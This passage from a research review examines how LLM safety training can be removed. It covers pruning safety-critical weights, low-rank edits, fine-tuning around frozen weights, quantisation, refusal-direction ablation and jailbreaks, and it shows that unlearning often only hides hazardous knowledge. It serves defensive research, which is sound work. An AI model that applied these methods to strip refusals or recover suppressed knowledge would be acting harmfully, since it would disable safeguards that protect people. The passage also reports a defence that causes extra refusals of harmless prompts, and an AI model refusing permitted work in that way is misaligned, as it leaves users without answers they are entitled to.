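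Two results suggest that which components are edited matters more than how few. In Gemma 2 9B, AUSteer scored 79.1% with randomly chosen activations, while an ordinary vector with all 3,584 coordinates scored 81.1%, so editing few components was not an advantage in itself. Azizi and colleagues also improved a vector that stayed dense, as would be expected if selection is what matters. Sparsity may still help indirectly, because a method that has to choose a few components is more likely to leave out harmful ones.

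The comparisons so far can't separate these effects completely, partly because of how they set steering strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained two steering vectors that each work for one task but steer the model towards an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt also trained a single vector that produces four different behaviours at four different strengths, so changing a vector's length can change what it does as well as how strongly it does it. Pruning shortens a vector unless the researcher rescales it, so a sparse and a dense vector with the same α may differ in more than their number of coordinates.

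A fairer test would vary the strength of both edits and compare their side effects at strengths where they achieve the intended effect equally well. For example, if two edits each make a model answer 80% of harmful requests, the more precise edit is the one that lowers the MMLU score less. The dense and sparse edits should use the same rule for changing activations and get the same amount of tuning, on questions excluded from the final score. The strength should also be tuned separately for random sets of the same size, since a set that fails at one strength might work at another.

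MMLU and perplexity can reveal general damage from an edit, but a model could keep the same scores on both while becoming more sycophantic or refusing harmless requests. Someone who wants to change only refusal also has to measure the other behaviours that the edit might affect.

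## Does sparsity make a model's safety training fragile?

Sparsity explains only part of the fragility. Removing less than 3% of a chat model's weights can make it stop refusing while leaving many of its other abilities intact. But freezing the weights that matter most for refusal does little to protect a model during later training, so there must be other ways to undo safety training.

The argument from sparsity to fragility has three steps:

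1. A model's safe behaviour depends on a small share of its parts.
2. Many of those parts do little for the model's general abilities.
3. A small change can therefore remove the safe behaviour and leave the abilities intact.

The argument doesn't imply that protecting those parts also protects the model's safety, and this approach has done badly in experiments.

### Separating safety from usefulness

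Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, ran the first systematic test of this argument, on the 7- and 13-billion-weight chat versions of Llama 2. They collected the 7-billion-weight model's refusals of 420 harmful instructions, along with helpful answers to ordinary instructions. They then scored every weight w separately on the two sets:

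score = average of |w × (gradient of the loss with respect to w)|

The score used here estimates how much the loss on the recorded answers would change if w were zero. Datta and colleagues used a similar score to find influential weights.

To find weights that matter only for safety, the paper took the q% of weights in each row of a weight matrix that matter most for refusals, then dropped any that were also among the p% that matter most for ordinary answers. Suppose a row has 1,000 weights and both cutoffs are 5%. If 30 of the 50 top safety weights are also top weights for usefulness, 20 remain, or 2% of the row. The paper calls these individual weights "neurons", a term that usually means hidden units.

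Wei and colleagues removed less than 3% of the weights and found almost no refusals, while average accuracy on six sets of questions stayed above 50%. That limit is generous, because a model at 50% has lost about two fifths of its advantage over guessing. The intact 7-billion-weight model scored 58%, and guessing would score about 37.5%. They also counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some of the successes may have been nonsense.

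Their second method gave cleaner evidence. It treats a weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts, called ranks, each of which writes along one output direction. Let Π_s project onto the output directions that matter most for refusals, and Π_u onto those that matter most for ordinary answers. The edit subtracts

ΔW = (I − Π_u) Π_s W

from W. This removes what W writes along the refusal directions, except for the part that ordinary answers also need. In one setting, the edit removed six safety ranks from each matrix and protected 96 useful ones. The model then answered 71% of harmful requests in normal use and more than 90% under two kinds of attack, with its accuracy still at 58%. Wei and colleagues put the safety-critical share at about 2.5% of ranks. This isn't comparable with 3% of weights, because removing one rank can change every weight in a matrix.

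When Wei and colleagues removed the top safety weights without excluding the useful parts, accuracy fell to about 35%, which is no better than guessing. Removing only the top safety rank out of 4,096 lowered it to 38%. Like massive activations, these parts are necessary for refusing because the model needs them for almost everything.

Safety and usefulness are partly separable in Llama 2, more so in the MLP blocks, where their top weights overlapped less than in the attention blocks. In later work, however, Chen and colleagues found that safety and helpfulness share most of their top neurons, and Li and colleagues found that the neurons linked to safety alone varied a lot between collections of prompts. A different collection of harmful requests might therefore identify a different 3%.

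### Freezing the critical weights

If later training removed safety by damaging these weights, freezing them should prevent the loss. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight model on harmless instructions while keeping its top-scoring safety weights fixed. These are the shares of harmful requests it answered afterwards:

| Weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
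|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing the critical weights helped when the model was fine-tuned on ten examples but made almost no difference with a hundred, even when two thirds of the weights couldn't change. Fine-tuning can evidently undo the effect of the critical weights without changing them. Wei and colleagues suggest that it creates new routes around the existing safety mechanism.

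Fine-tuning could stop a chat model from refusing even if the weights that produce its refusals are frozen. Suppose the model refuses when a signal for refusing, R, is larger than a signal for answering, C, and that R = 5 and C = 3 for some harmful request. Setting R to zero stops the refusal, so the weights that produce R are necessary for it. But fine-tuning can also stop the refusal by raising C to 6 while R stays at 5. Freezing those weights doesn't guarantee that R stays at 5 either, because their inputs come from earlier layers that can still change.

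Another defence lets all the weights change but keeps each update at right angles to the directions that matter for safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that this protection fails over time. Early updates may avoid the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss gradually bends the path towards them. Under certain conditions, the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time. Constant acceleration a gives a feel for where the fourth power comes from. After time t, the weights have moved a distance d = ½at² in a sensitive direction. If the damage grows with the square of that distance, then

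damage ∝ d² ∝ t⁴

Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by 16. A check on the first few updates would miss nearly all of it.

Reviews of the field differ on how well freezing works. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) calls it effective at maintaining baseline safety but says it limits a model's ability to adapt to new tasks. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) repeats the finding that freezing safety-critical neurons doesn't generally prevent later attacks, and describes a method that freezes whole middle layers. These descriptions are compatible if freezing slows the loss of safety without stopping it, as the column for ten examples suggests.

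Training on a harmless task can also work against safety more directly. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model to classify the sentiment of short texts while also training it to refuse harmful requests. In a large fraction of training steps, the gradients for the two goals pointed in partly opposite directions, so an update that improved performance on one would have worsened it on the other.

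### Does compression damage the same small set?

Quantisation rounds weights to a small number of allowed values, which changes nearly all of them slightly. If safety were fragile in general, this rounding should reliably damage it. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) argues that untargeted disturbances such as rounding, random noise and hardware faults may be enough to weaken safety.

Measurements of how compression affects safety are mixed. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that storing weights in fewer bits consistently increased the attack success rate. But *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites work in which moderate rounding after training made models more resistant to attack and only excessive rounding made them less resistant. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that compression can strengthen a model's tendency to refuse. *Jagged Robustness* (2026)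 notes that the effect also differs between areas of safety.

Quantisation-aware training, which trains a model while simulating the rounding, harms safety more consistently. This may be because further training weakens refusals even without rounding.

Ordinary quality checks may not reveal damage to a model's safety training. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) describes models that became unsafe again after rounding, although their perplexity stayed low. This fits the claim that safety and general ability are separable, but it doesn't show that the damage was in a small set of weights.

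*Q-resafe* comes closest to testing that. It repairs a quantised model by updating only the weights it identifies as critical for safety. The attack success rate was 1.6% with the repair and 42.2% when the share of updated weights was set to zero. A share of zero should mean no repair, so the comparison shows only that the repair works. The paper also presents it as evidence that identifying the critical weights matters, but updating an equal number of random weights would be a better control for that.

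Rounding could also harm safety by erasing small weight changes. Suppose a quantised model can store only multiples of 0.1. If safety training moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5 and the change disappears. A change from 0.52 to 0.88 would survive, because 0.88 rounds to 0.9. Safety training that makes tiny changes to millions of weights would therefore be more vulnerable to rounding than training that makes large changes to a few, so sparsity might make safety training less fragile in this case.

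*Q-realign* (2026) shows that compression and safety needn't conflict. It adjusts the rounding settings in quantisation so that compressing the model also restores safety lost in earlier fine-tuning.

### Spread out but still easy to remove

Some of the evidence on refusal steering contradicts the idea that safety depends on only a few parts of a model. Steering a random half of the coordinates was almost enough to stop Llama 3.2 3B from refusing, and editing only the blocks that Siu and colleagues had left out had a clear effect in Qwen3-4B.

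This redundancy can help refusal survive random damage, but refusal can still be easy to remove deliberately, because the units that carry it aren't independent backups. Suppose ten units each contribute 1 to a total, and the model refuses when the total is above 5. It can lose any four units and still refuse. But a single edit along the direction that all ten share can halve every contribution, which lowers the total to 5 and ends the refusal.

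Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, describe current models as "fail-open" because several directions affect refusal, but ablating just one is enough to stop it. They also found that six kinds of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training) weakened activations along the difference-in-means direction by up to 83%. These prompts didn't edit the models' weights or activations directly, so the weakness matters even when outsiders can't access a model's internals.

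### Defences that use only the safety neurons

A developer can respond to sparsity by protecting the critical neurons, by training only those neurons, or by making the model rely on more of them. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, compared methods of all three kinds:

- **SN-Tune** trains only the safety neurons.
- **SafeNeuron** freezes the safety neurons during further safety training, to push the model to build other routes to refusal.
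- **Distributed safety alignment (DSA)**, the researchers' own method, switches off the neurons that contribute most to refusal, by default 8,000 of them, and trains the model to refuse without them. It also switches off a random 15% of the others at each step, so that refusal doesn't settle in a new small group.

In Llama 3.2 3B, 8,000 neurons would be about 3.5% of the total. The next table shows what share of 313 harmful requests each model answered after the strongest of the main pruning attacks on its safety neurons.

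| Model | No defence | SN-Tune | Ordinary safety training | SafeNeuron | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 79% | 81% | 56% | 44% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81% | 80% | 65% | 48% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 87% | 78% | 58% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 82% | 81% | 18% | 6% |
| Llama 1B | 67% | 66% | 42% | 36% | 12% |
| Llama 3B | 56% | 53% | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| Llama 8B | 71% | 68% | 45% | 17% | 2% |

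Training only the safety neurons achieved almost nothing, and it barely changed how the models behaved before pruning. Qwen2.5 1.5B, for example, answered 59 of the 313 requests instead of 60. *NeST* (2026) presents this approach more favourably. Its method groups similar safety neurons, learns one shared update for each group and freezes the rest of the model. This trains far fewer parameters than ordinary fine-tuning, but that doesn't by itself make the result harder to undo.

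DSA did best in every model, although its advantage over ordinary safety training was small in Llama 3B. Some of its lead may come from tuning, because Xie and colleagues chose DSA's settings by model size but ran the other methods with their published settings.

Both methods seem to do little harm to the models' other abilities. SafeNeuron lowered scores on the GSM8K arithmetic problems by about 2.6 points in the 3- and 7-billion-weight Qwen models. DSA raised scores in every model, by 7 points in Qwen2.5 7B, possibly because its training data included reasoning problems. But these scores seem to have been measured before pruning, so a low figure in the table could also mean that pruning left a model writing nonsense.

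NeuronGuard also trains a model to refuse with its safety neurons switched off, but it searches for those neurons again at regular intervals and switches off any new ones it finds. Gao, Quan and colleagues argue that a list made at the start goes out of date because safety moves to other neurons as the weights change. If the gradients for safety and for the user's task conflict, the method picks one at random and removes the part of it that opposes the other, as directional ablation removes a direction from an activation. Gao, Quan and colleagues report attack success rates near zero in three models, with the user's task largely unaffected.

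NeuronGuard trains a classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and picks the neurons with the largest weights. This is a weakness because a neuron can help predict whether a prompt is harmful without affecting refusal. Wei and colleagues found that more than half of Llama 2's attention heads predicted whether a prompt was harmful with over 95% accuracy. But removing the most predictive heads stopped refusals less selectively than removing the weights that mattered only for safety.

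### Building independent routes to refusal

Coalson and Hong spread refusal over directions instead of neurons. In each of ten rounds, they find a direction that controls refusal, ablate it together with all those found earlier, and train the model to refuse anyway. With h for the residual stream, the edit during training is

h ← h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are unit vectors at right angles that span every direction found so far.

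Ablating all the refusal directions at once during training makes them independent of one another. After this training, Llama 3 8B answered only 1% of harmful requests even with all ten directions ablated. A version trained with only the newest direction ablated answered 97%. That version had also learned several directions that could cause refusal, but they depended on one another.

Real routes to refusal don't fail independently. If they did, three routes that each failed on 30% of attacks would all fail together on only 2.7% (0.3³). In Llama 3 8B, the jailbreaks weakened the first five directions together, by 10% to 58%, though no attack suppressed all five. The last five directions were hardly active on harmful prompts, so the model may have learned to refuse in some way that a search for directions can't detect.

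The results below are averages over six kinds of jailbreak. The last two columns show how many XSTest prompts each model answered. These prompts are harmless but resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Jailbreak success before | After | Harmless prompts answered before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
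| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

The main drawback is extra refusals. On average, the models answered 80% of XSTest prompts, down from 92%. Coalson and Hong report average compliance of 88.5%, but that figure also includes everyday instructions, which the models nearly always answer. The true drop may be larger, because the training data included 200 other XSTest prompts. Each score is also based on only 50 prompts. General accuracy fell by less than one point in every model.

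It is less clear that independent routes are the best way to stop jailbreaks. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations during training without aiming to create independent routes. It reduced jailbreak success to 2.1% on average, compared with 1.6% for Coalson and Hong's method. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but Coalson and Hong's method caused fewer unnecessary refusals.

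### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. Unlearning is meant to remove it, but in November 2026 Shone and Dunlap, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide it instead.

Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been trained to forget material about cyberattacks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the tests in detail. In the usual test, a model chooses A, B, C or D on 1,987 questions, and some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. They also compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer. By this measure, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly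 before unlearning.

The methods hid answers in two main ways. Some disrupted the model's computation whenever it processed text about cybersecurity. A 2024 research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, had already found this disruption in one method, which filled the residual stream with "junk" on hazardous topics. Removing the junk mostly restored coherent answers. Other methods let the model compute the answer and then suppressed it in the last layers, by making neurons that are active on all text 3 to 50 times stronger, or more.

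Both kinds of change can be shallow, meaning that a small edit reverses much of their effect. In models from two of the methods, removing one direction raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In some models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the suppressed answers. Removing knowledge itself takes a larger edit. For 15 of 18 facts in the companion study, Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons per fact to make a model lose it.

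Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on others that couldn't be worked out from the first set. According to 凤凰网, accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of such training, and argues that the way models are organised prevents a capability from being cleanly removed once it has been learned. Rounding a model's weights can also undo unlearning by accident. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* cites a study in which quantised models recovered up to 83% of the information they had supposedly forgotten.

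Hiding knowledge without permanently removing it may be enough for some purposes. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes research that aims to limit access to such knowledge while letting trusted users keep it. But keeping a model's weights private doesn't guarantee that hidden knowledge stays hidden. Microsoft Research's post *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that models that passed standard tests of forgetting could still reveal the information when researchers changed the questions or used strategic prompts. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).
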